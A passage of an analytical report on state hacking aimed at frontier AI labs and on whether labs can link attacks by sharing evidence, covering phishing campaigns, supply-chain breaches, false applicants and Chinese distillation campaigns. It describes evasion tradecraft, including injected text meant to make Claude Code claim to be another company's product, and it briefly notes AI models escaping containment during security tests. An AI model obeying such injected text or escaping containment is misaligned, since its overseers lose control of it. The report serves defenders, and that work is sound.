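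Other state operations are far less careful. Since April 2025, one group has sent phishing emails to Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists, and to journalists who write about them. *Tall Tales*, a Citizen Lab report (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026), found that the group frequently used the same domains and impersonated the same people against different targets. Proofpoint had seen the same infrastructure, including in attacks on Taiwan's chip industry.

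Brown and colleagues are highly confident that the group works for the Chinese government, and think it may be a private contractor with several unrelated contracts. Leaked documents from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show that it priced data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000 and access to a Vietnamese traffic police website at $15,000. At these prices, a contractor cannot build much for a single victim, and it loses little if one victim discovers the intrusion.

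In October 2026, agencies from seven countries described hackers supported by another Chinese contractor, Integrity Technology Group. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) lists eight software flaws, dating from 2014 to 2023. The agencies also published indicators for other organisations to search for, which is worth doing only if some of the indicators are likely to recur.

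The same hackers stole email in Southeast Asia with a scanner containing more than 1,300 scripts, and ran a website where third parties could read the stolen messages, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026). Such a website is risky for the hackers because an investigator who got into it might identify many victims at once.

Shared malware can also connect several groups. The Hacker News' *Three China-Nexus Espionage Campaigns Linked Through Sparrow Malware Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company Check Point linked three espionage campaigns on three continents through one family of tools. So Chinese state hackers still reuse tools often enough for defenders to find the overlap, though BRICKSTORM shows that some avoid doing so.

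### Which team would go after weights

A state would probably send its better hackers against a frontier developer, because a contractor who relies on flaws from 2023 and earlier is unlikely to get far into one that installs its updates. The BRICKSTORM attackers already have most of the relevant skills, since they know how to read administrators' email, enter code stores and stay for a year on equipment that nobody monitors. Intruders like these would probably leave few domains or files at one lab that also appear at others.

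However, contractors do not always wait for orders. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals and alleged that some had broken into organisations on their own initiative and sold the data to the Chinese government. Model weights would be an obvious thing to sell. A hacker who happened to find a way into a lab might use whatever tools they already had, including ones that defenders had seen elsewhere.

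A state might also divide the work among several groups. Brown and colleagues think the group behind the reused domains probably only breaks into email accounts, and that other groups may do the rest. If a contractor like this approached engineers at Alder and Birch, the labs could match its domains and false identities. A more careful team could then use the stolen passwords to enter each lab with new tools. The match would show that the same people had targeted both labs, but the evidence of entry would be different at each.

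Birch could still use the match. Microsoft found the later SolarWinds implants by starting from a known backdoor and looking for unfamiliar activity soon afterwards. Birch could similarly review activity over the following months on every account the contractor had approached. It would look for anything unusual on those few accounts, rather than for Alder's indicators on all accounts, so the search could still work if the attackers used new tools.

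This would fail if the careful team never needed a contractor. In the BRICKSTORM cases where some evidence of how the attackers got in survived, it pointed to remote-access and other internet-facing equipment, not to emails or fake recruiters. An attacker who comes in through a firewall may never contact an employee. The labs could then find many matching approaches to their employees by a contractor, but no trace of the team that had broken in.

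More than one team may also be involved. Brown and colleagues found two separate groups targeting the same organisation of investigative journalists. One sent large numbers of emails, while the other invented detailed personas but made frequent technical mistakes. If both had approached Alder and only the second had approached Birch, a comparison could correctly find a match and still miss the first group's activity at Alder.

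The lack of public cases is not yet reassuring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on February 12, 2026, says that Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state groups it tracks. But an intrusion that began after mid-January 2025 and lasted 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, would still have been undiscovered when the report was published.

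### Whether AI makes separate tools cheaper

States could afford separate tools for each victim even before AI could write much software. Kaspersky estimated that ProjectSauron needed several specialist teams and a budget in the millions of dollars. Even a $10 million budget would come to about $330,000 for each of the 30 victims, far below the $5 million per lab in the earlier cost comparison. Microsoft estimated that the SolarWinds attackers took only about a month to choose their victims and prepare separate implants and servers.

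AI is therefore likely to change contractors' behaviour more than elite teams' behaviour. A contractor who charges $15,000 cannot pay programmers to make new tools for each job, but might pay for an AI model to do it. The early approaches to employees would then be harder to match across labs, and past cases suggest that labs would otherwise find the most matches at this stage.

Attackers have already begun to make emails to different victims look unrelated. Proofpoint described one attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at a single company, using a different account, property and wording each time, so a filter that looked for repeated text would have found none. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Proofpoint concludes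 that defenders should compare what messages ask people to do. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells email security, but the example supports it.

Labs could apply the same idea to recruiters. If false recruiters contacted engineers at Alder and Birch using different names, employers and stories, but both asked the engineers to run a coding test on a work laptop, that request would link the two approaches. It would be weak evidence by itself, since real recruiters set coding tests too. The link would also be much harder to see than in Proofpoint's example, where all 30 conversations took place at one company. If five labs each received one message, nobody could notice a pattern unless the labs compared them.

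There is less evidence about malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state hackers using its Gemini models to write and debug tools, translate code and research software flaws. A North Korean group that poses as recruiters used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at security and defence companies. Google also found an experimental program that used Gemini to generate part of its own code while running and left no file from that stage on the disk. Google had not seen any state group gain a fundamentally new capability this way. But these findings describe late 2025, and AI models have become much better at programming since then.

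Attackers who use a commercial AI model let its developer see their plans. Google saw one group use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, then soon afterwards send phishing emails to all of those accounts. Google would have known that one actor was behind the emails even if they had nothing in common. A frontier developer might discover in this way that one of its customers was preparing to attack another lab. A careful state can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

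AI could also help defenders spot the traits that currently need an analyst. A model can search months of logs from two companies for the same unusual sequence of actions, much faster than a person could. There is little public evidence yet of how well this works on real intrusions, and a model that compares thousands of ordinary events will find many coincidences. And if Alder and Birch don't share their logs, better analysis will help each of them find its own intruder but won't reveal that the two intruders are the same.

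## Observed targeting of the people and suppliers AI labs share

An attacker can write new malware for every lab but has to get in through existing people and companies. Evidence left with a shared target, such as an engineer, a contractor or a cloud service, may therefore link two operations even if the attacker's tools inside the labs have nothing in common.

Since 2024, hackers linked to China have emailed OpenAI's staff and US experts on AI policy, and criminals have breached a data contractor that works for several frontier developers. None of these cases establishes that one state group targeted two frontier developers, or that anybody took weights.

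### Emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, a hacking group that Proofpoint calls UNK_SweetSpecter emailed fewer than ten people in the United States. All of them seemed to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. The message came from a free email account, was about AI and had a zip archive attached. Opening the file inside installed SugarGh0st RAT, which lets an attacker run commands, take screenshots and copy files. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an old remote-control program that many attackers used against activists.

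The organisation was almost certainly OpenAI. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, reports that a group of that name emailed some of the company's employees in May. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with error messages, and their attachment installed SugarGh0st. Neither company states that these were the same emails, but the month, the malware and the group's name all match, and OpenAI's picture of the email came from Proofpoint.

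OpenAI's security controls stopped the hackers' emails from reaching corporate accounts, but OpenAI learned what the emails were from another organisation's security team. A large company blocks so many emails that a blocked one is a weak signal. The hackers also wrote to employees' personal accounts, which company filters do not normally cover. OpenAI describes all the attempts as failed, so the case is evidence of targeting but not of a successful break-in.

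Proofpoint could link the emails to earlier attacks even though the group had changed the domain that controlled its malware, so a search for the old domains would have found nothing. The new domain had briefly shared an IP address with an old one, and all of the group's known servers were on the same hosting network. The shortcut file in the archive was also nearly identical to files that the security company Cisco Talos had already made public, down to the same false timestamps.

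The earlier attacks were on a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. As in the NXP and airline cases, the evidence that could have warned the AI company came from outside its industry.

One of the files that Proofpoint listed was a software library that other attackers had also used, so a lab that found only this file would have had weak grounds for suspecting SweetSpecter. Cisco Talos later found the SugarGh0st malware in campaigns that used government-themed documents, and cited Proofpoint's case as a sign that use of the malware was spreading. A match on the malware alone might therefore wrongly link attacks by two different groups.

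It is also unclear who the group worked for. OpenAI suspected it was based in China. Proofpoint found signs that the operators used Chinese, but had no stronger evidence of who they were. Proofpoint thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, which could include weights but also research plans or the names of colleagues.

OpenAI then found a group of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure as the emails, which is evidence an ordinary victim would not have had. The accounts' users had asked how to exploit the systems of a prominent car manufacturer, what to call attachments so that filters would not block them, and how to reword a job recruitment message. OpenAI could see that SweetSpecter was interested in other industries and might pose as a recruiter next.

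OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) similarly describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of two groups that security companies had already reported. At least one account had been registered with an email address that hackers had reportedly also used for phishing. A frontier developer's customer records can therefore contain traits that link attacks on other organisations, including other labs. A careful state can avoid leaving such traits in ChatGPT or Gemini accounts by running an open-weight model itself.

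News coverage of Proofpoint's findings appeared by May 16, 2024, eight days after Proofpoint first saw most of the files. Any lab that had kept its email and network records could then have searched them for the published indicators. But OpenAI is the only frontier developer publicly linked to these emails, so it is unclear from this case whether the same group approached several labs.

### Policy experts and a false Anthropic employee

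Two years later, a group that Proofpoint tracks as TA419 approached people less closely connected to the weights. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the group as aligned with China and reports that it posed as prominent economists and AI policy figures in July 2026. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reports that it targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations.

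*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) refers to AI companies in its headline and opening sentence, but it lists the recipients' employers as universities, think tanks and law firms. Anyone counting attacks on AI labs from headlines would wrongly include this campaign.

From July 8, TA419 sent emails posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The first emails contained no links and invited people to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report. If someone replied, the hackers sent a shortened link to an imitation of Microsoft's OneDrive. The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft as the victim typed them (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). Microsoft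 accepted the login, and the hackers kept the session cookies, which let a browser stay signed in without the password.

In an earlier campaign, in February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military's use of Claude, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic's logs might contain no trace of this email, because the hackers could send it without using Anthropic's systems. A lab may therefore need an outsider to forward the evidence before it can learn that a spy group is using its name.

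Otto adds that Proofpoint identified no victims and did not say whether the hackers had got into any accounts. Like the SweetSpecter emails, the campaign is evidence only of targeting.

Markovic reports that TA419 usually registers its domains through NameSilo, gives them names that suggest file sharing or cloud services, and puts them behind Cloudflare, a network that carries traffic for other websites. The group has also registered domains that misspell "Heritage" to imitate the Heritage Foundation, a think tank.

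Cloudflare hides the kind of link that exposed SweetSpecter, because an investigator who looks up one of TA419's domains sees Cloudflare's address instead of the hackers' server. Cloudflare and NameSilo both have many legitimate customers, so the use of either is weak evidence by itself. TA419's most distinctive trait may be the script it added to a free phishing tool, which shows the hackers how far each victim has got with logging in and ticks "Keep me signed in" on the victim's behalf. But a target who ignores the first email never reaches the page that contains the script.

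Impersonating well-known people is a weaker trait because other groups do it too. SecurityBrief Australia reported that in July and August 2025 another Chinese group, TA415, posed as the chair of the congressional committee on competition with China. Using Anthropic's name is even more common. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a phishing campaign that imitated Anthropic and reached more than 2,000 organisations in three days in April 2026. A search for all emails from people posing as Anthropic employees would mostly find attacks like that one.

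With so few recipients, each organisation may have received only one or two emails. Proofpoint could see a pattern because it filters email for many organisations. Mascellino (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that TA419 had been targeting think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan since at least April 2025, but that the first public account of the group was Proofpoint's report of October 2026. A lab that received one of these emails before then would have had no published indicators to compare it with.

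Investigators can also link attacks on policy circles to a much wider set of targets. Greig reports that Cisco Talos began with phishing emails to academics, think tanks and civil society groups in Taiwan in March 2026, then identified 16 organisations in eight countries that the same hackers had affected or targeted, and about 350 compromised machines. The hackers used one backdoor across the campaign, which gave investigators far more evidence to match than TA419's emails did.

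AI policy experts can't normally open a lab's weight files, so hacking one would still have left TA419 several steps from the weights. Proofpoint believes TA419 was gathering intelligence on how US AI policy was developing. However, a policy expert may exchange emails with staff at several labs. A hacker who controlled the expert's email account could write to all of them from a genuine address and quote real conversations, much as attackers reused stolen documents to deceive Uyghur activists. There is no public evidence that TA419 has done this. If it did, the expert's account would link the attacks on the labs even if each email carried different malware.

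### Applicants with false identities

An actor can also try to get a job at a lab. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing before its November 2026 stock market listing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

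The statement is firm evidence that people have applied to Anthropic under false names, since the company describes this as having already happened. It does not establish that they worked for a state or wanted model weights, and some may have wanted only a salary. It also does not show whether the same people applied to OpenAI or Google.

If they did, the developers might have a good chance of matching them. Most applications fail, so someone who badly wants to work at a frontier developer has reason to try several. An applicant also has to provide more material than a hacker does, such as a work history, references, a phone number and a face for the video interview. Preparing this again for each lab takes effort, although AI is making it easier.

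Honest engineers also apply to several labs. Suppose 5,000 people apply to both Alder and Birch in a year, and ten of them use false identities. A list of everyone who applied to both would be 99.8% honest people. The labs should look instead for contradictions, such as the same face with two names or the same phone number on two unrelated applications. But to find these, they would have to compare the personal data of thousands of innocent people, which may be harder to justify than exchanging a list of domains.

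Some attackers pose as recruiters and approach a company's employees instead of applying for jobs there, as happened at AstraZeneca. SweetSpecter's operators asked ChatGPT to reword a recruitment message, which suggests that the group had considered this tactic. The North Koreans whom Google observed posing as recruiters were researching security and defence companies, not AI labs.

A false applicant who gets the job could get much closer to the weights than any of the hackers who sent these emails, because the lab would give them a laptop and an account. They might leave no malware for another lab to search for. The developers have responded mostly by watching their own people and buildings. Constantin reports that Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor staff, and that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices.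 These measures may catch a spy at one lab, but they don't help another lab recognise the same person unless the first shares what it found.

Constantin also lists a hidden microphone in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that have drawn attention to state espionage in Silicon Valley. Such a device can record what staff say about the weights but can't copy the files. It may leave no trace in computer logs, so another lab would need a description of the device to look for a similar one.

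### Mercor and other suppliers

Someone with a false identity could join a supplier that several labs share instead of joining a lab. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, adds Google DeepMind and reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from model developers. All three developers that meet the strict definition of "frontier" have therefore used the same contractor.

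In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications with AI services. They used stolen credentials to publish two altered versions of the library, which were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor was one of thousands of affected organisations.

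Criminals appear to have carried out the breach. Investigators attributed the altered versions to a group called TeamPCP, whose wider campaign included ransomware. SANS (2026), a security training organisation that was tracking the campaign, reports that an extortion group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Lapsus$ wanted to be paid for the data, so it may have exaggerated the amount.

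The four terabytes of Mercor data were not model weights, though a set of frontier weights might be about that size. The concern was that the attackers had learned how Mercor's customers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). TechRepublic reports that OpenAI was investigating whether its proprietary training data had leaked. Attackers were confirmed to have entered Mercor's systems and probably stole its data, but there was no evidence that they entered any of the labs' systems.

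Matching evidence was unusually easy because every victim had installed one of the same two versions, and any lab could search its machines for those version numbers. This makes r equal to 1 in the earlier formula, and with thousands of victims, somebody almost certainly notices. If s stays at 0.8, Birch's chance of learning that it has the altered library is about 82% (its own 10%, plus 80% of the remaining 90%).

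But this is only the chance of finding the library, and what somebody did next with a password it stole could still go unnoticed. A state could install separate tools afterwards, as the SolarWinds attackers did, and cleaning up the library would not remove them.

A state could also use passwords that criminals had already stolen. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August 2026 that data from more than 2,500 organisations affected by the LiteLLM breach had appeared online. Any intelligence service could have downloaded it. If one then used a leaked password to log in to a lab, the password might be the only connection investigators found with TeamPCP, and they could easily mistake the intrusion for another crime.

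One account, the security company Halborn's *Explained* (2026), connects the Mercor breach with the data-labelling contractors' unauthorised use of the frontier model Claude Mythos Preview in April. Even if the two are connected, those users could only send requests to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody broke into Anthropic's core networks.

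LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October 2026. In May the project had accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. It removed the file but did not cancel the key, and an attacker used it to distribute another altered version of LiteLLM. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that this version was downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

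Within about four and a half hours of uploading the altered version, the attacker was testing stolen passwords for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models each account could use. This fits an attacker who wants to run models at other people's expense better than one who wants to copy weights. But nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and skill is becoming a poor way to tell a state from a criminal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI lets attackers operate faster and more widely with fewer resources.

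The attacker's tests would also have left records at Amazon, which could compare them across all affected customers. A lab could see only the attempts on its own accounts. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, described the tests publicly, so the labs did not have to work out for themselves that the attempts were connected.

State groups also attack widely used software. Hackers linked to North Korea compromised Axios, a programming package that developers download about 100 million times a week, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). A lab that found the compromised package would learn little about whether it was specifically targeted, because many other companies would have it too.

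Labs also share the companies that test their models. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that one vendor was involved in incidents at all three developers. These were failures to contain AI models during security tests, not thefts by outsiders, as the headline might suggest. But a spy inside such a vendor could learn about several labs' unreleased models, and the vendor's logs might be the only place where evidence from those labs appeared together.

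### Cloud accounts

Most of these targets do not give direct access to the weights, but a developer's cloud account may contain the weight files. An intruder with the right administrator's password could reach them without entering the developer's office network.

The best public figures come from the security company CrowdStrike, whose June 2026 report attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to hackers linked to China, according to eWeek. The report named five Chinese groups that had targeted the technology sector more than any other. A separate CrowdStrike report found that state groups' intrusions into cloud systems rose 266% in 2025.

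These figures, including the 58%, cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike detected and could attribute. A group that makes new tools for each victim is harder to detect and identify. The growth figure is hard to interpret without the number of intrusions behind it, since a rise from 300 to 1,098 and a rise from three to 11 are both increases of about 266%. CrowdStrike also sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise growth. None of this makes the figures wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often states break into frontier developers' systems.

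CrowdStrike's account of one group, Murky Panda, is more useful for matching evidence across labs. The group tried likely passwords on accounts at more than 340 mostly American organisations, a technique called password spraying. Technology companies were among the most affected. If the group tried several labs from the same servers, a company that manages logins for all of them could recognise the attempts as one campaign, as Microsoft did for vaccine developers. But eWeek names no frontier developer among the targets, and the group's attempts alone don't show that it got into any accounts.

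With five groups active, different ones might also enter Alder's and Birch's accounts and leave no traits in common. Criminals also sell access. CrowdStrike counted advertisements for access to 277 technology companies, almost 30% more than a year earlier. If a state bought access to two labs from two sellers, the signs of entry might not point to the state or to a common actor.

### Comparing the shared targets

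| Shared target | Which labs did it connect? | Did one actor's traits recur? | Who held the record? | Distance from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff (SweetSpecter, 2024) | Only OpenAI, as far as is known | Yes, at three other kinds of organisation | Proofpoint and OpenAI | Some staff may have access, but the emails failed |
| AI policy experts (TA419, 2026) | None known, though experts may know staff at several | Yes, in campaigns since April 2025 | Proofpoint, and Microsoft for any logins | Several steps |
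| Applicants with false identities | Only Anthropic, as far as is known | Not known | Anthropic | Close, if the lab hires them |
| Mercor (criminals, March 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as customers | Yes, the same altered library at thousands of organisations | Mercor, LiteLLM and security companies | Training data and methods |
| LiteLLM users (unidentified attacker, October 2026) | None named | Yes, the same package and password tests | Wiz, and probably Amazon | Close, if a stolen password opens a lab's cloud account |
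| Technology companies' cloud accounts | None named | Yes, in Murky Panda's password attempts | CrowdStrike | Closest, because the accounts may contain weights |

Mercor is the only target in the table that clearly connects all three leading developers, and the criminals who attacked it hit thousands of organisations. The two groups linked to China each emailed a handful of people, and Proofpoint recognised their traits mainly because it had seen them elsewhere. Suppliers are therefore often best placed to notice that the same actor is targeting several developers, but they may not know which of their customers' employees have access to the weights.

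Public evidence is scarcest for intrusions into the systems closest to the weights. This could be because few intruders get that far, or because outsiders see less of what happens there. Emails pass through an outside company's filters, but the logs of a lab's own cloud account may be visible only to the lab and its host, and neither has to publish what it finds.

### Google's report of no direct attacks

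In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state groups it tracks. This is the best evidence that states are not yet stealing weights. Few organisations are better placed to know, since Google develops its own frontier models, hosts Anthropic's and owns Mandiant.

Google can see attacks on its own systems better than attacks on OpenAI's. Under the statement's wording, an email to an engineer might not count as a direct attack on a model, so the SweetSpecter emails arguably would not have contradicted it even if they had arrived in 2025. The statement also would not cover an intrusion by a group that Google did not track or could not identify.

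Google's statement is consistent with either no attacks by states or attacks so careful that nobody noticed them. A simple calculation suggests that the lack of detections is stronger evidence against many attacks than against one. Suppose that no attacks, one careful attack and 20 attacks are equally likely at first. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each attack, they will miss a single attack 90% of the time but miss all 20 only about 12% of the time. Given that nobody noticed anything, the chances become about 49% for no attacks, 45% for one attack and 6% for 20.

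Google's report is therefore good evidence against a large, clumsy campaign but very weak evidence against one careful intrusion. Even the case against a large campaign assumes that each attack had an independent chance of being discovered, which would be wrong if all 20 used the same unknown flaw.

Evidence from 2026 has not settled the matter. TA419's campaigns took place outside the labs, and Anthropic's denial that anyone took weights in April covered only one incident. No frontier developer is known to have publicly confirmed that a state stole its weights. To do so, a developer would have to discover the theft and then disclose it more fully than NXP first disclosed its breach.

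Google also gives a reason why states might not have tried to steal weights: a customer can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. This makes it more believable that no attacks happened in 2025 than it would be for chip designs, which a thief usually can't get by becoming a customer. But distillation copies only some of a model's abilities, and the developer can close the accounts. A state that wanted the whole model, or an unreleased one, would still have to steal the weights.

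## Distillation campaigns as a case where several labs saw the same actors

US agencies and the developers themselves have named the same Chinese companies in distillation campaigns against several developers. Distilling a model gives a company part of what stealing the weights would, and the targets are the same few developers. These campaigns therefore show that having so few victims doesn't make it impossible to match evidence between them.

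### Six companies and four developers

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from US models since at least late 2024, and they list the models each company used.

| Company | Claude (Anthropic) | GPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Grok (SpaceXAI, earlier xAI) | Period |
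|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From mid-2025 or earlier |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | By mid-2026 |

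Every company on the list used models from at least two developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had five of the six actors in common, and Anthropic and Google had three.

Some of the details are wrong or odd. The agencies place DeepSeek's activity between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list for DeepSeek includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers without OpenAI seeing anything. Dropping these entries would not change the table, because both lists include other models from the same developers.

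According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across several providers so that no single one would detect them. They used cloud companies, resellers that strip out information about the user, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare the activity they see. They also recommend checks a developer can make alone, such as looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

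China rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urging the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Mao had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

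The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic also says, but this doesn't answer the accusation that the companies used false accounts to get around the developers' restrictions. A better reason for caution is that the advisory is not fully independent of the developers, who compete with the companies it names. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies cite industry disclosures about proxy networks, and some of their findings closely match what Anthropic published seven months earlier.

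The advisory is also not evidence of a state operation, because the agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government directed them. SecureWorld points out that even the awareness is an inference.

### How Anthropic recognised the companies

Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

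A single request was usually weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic could connect these requests by itself because they were all in its own records.

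Anthropic then used several traits to work out who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and the request metadata led to specific researchers at the company. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. An intelligence service that wanted weights would not publish its staff's profiles or its plans, so some of these methods would not work against it.

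The proxies can also produce false matches. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If Alder and Birch both found this network's addresses in their logs, they would have identified the same reseller, but the customer could be MiniMax at Alder and a student at Birch.

To link the customers themselves, labs need identifying traits from the requests. The agencies describe a useful example, in which MiniMax sent text meant to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. If another developer found the same text in requests to its own programming tool, it would have a strong match even if every address and account was different.

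SecureWorld adds that the companies automatically removed identifying information and sent requests through central systems that could switch between models and providers. This makes the companies harder to block, but the switching could also link their activity at different labs. If such a system moved to Birch's models whenever Alder closed its accounts, Birch would see a sudden rise in requests shortly afterwards, and the two labs could match the timing even if they had seen no addresses in common.

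The companies were therefore trying to hide, but Anthropic still identified them. The size of the campaigns alone does not explain this, since DeepSeek's was only about a ninetieth as large as MiniMax's. But Anthropic may have missed smaller or more careful campaigns.

### Whether one lab's evidence exposed a campaign at another

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three developers were sharing information through an industry forum to detect distillation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, instead says the companies announced plans to do so. The sharing had probably already started by then, because Anthropic wrote in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud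 providers and authorities.

There is no public example of a lab discovering a campaign because of another lab's data. The closest is Anthropic's February account, in which the company says that "in some cases" industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. This correlation across victims helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible, but Anthropic says it found the activity itself. It does not say whether the partners were other labs or cloud companies.

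One outside company, Microsoft, did see distillation aimed at OpenAI. In 2024, its security researchers observed people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, a legal and policy website. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and hosts its models, so it is more like the suppliers in earlier cases than a rival lab. It is unclear whether OpenAI had already noticed the activity.

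Google appears to have detected at least one campaign on its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the language of the user's question. Google's systems detected the attack in real time. Google did not name the attacker, so outsiders can't tell whether it was one of the six companies.

OpenAI also accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to that committee. So OpenAI and Anthropic accused the same company in the same month. They might have exchanged evidence first, or each might have found it separately. DeepSeek was also an obvious suspect, since OpenAI and Microsoft had first accused it shortly after it released its R1 model in January 2025, according to FDD.

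Nobody has published when each lab first flagged each company, though those dates would help to separate these possibilities. If OpenAI had found Moonshot's accounts a week after receiving Anthropic's list, the list would probably have led it to them, but the list could only have confirmed the finding if OpenAI had made it months before.

The lack of an example may also mean that the labs rarely need each other's help against distillation. Suppose each of four labs has a 90% chance of noticing a campaign by itself. With the earlier formula's values for sharing and common reuse (0.8 and 0.6), the other three labs would add about five percentage points to Birch's chance of noticing it. If each lab noticed 10% of campaigns, the others would add about 12 points. Matching evidence would therefore be more useful for quiet campaigns, although it is easiest for noisy ones.

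The exchange did not stop further attempts. Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign that ran from April 22 to June 5, 2026, starting 16 days after news of the exchange. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is well over the total for the three companies Anthropic accused in February. It is not publicly known whether other labs' data helped Anthropic find the campaign.

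### How weight theft differs

The distillation cases show that even a few victims can find matching evidence when the actor has to act often and where they can see it. A weight thief may not have to do either. The table compares distillation with weight theft, starting with the most important differences.

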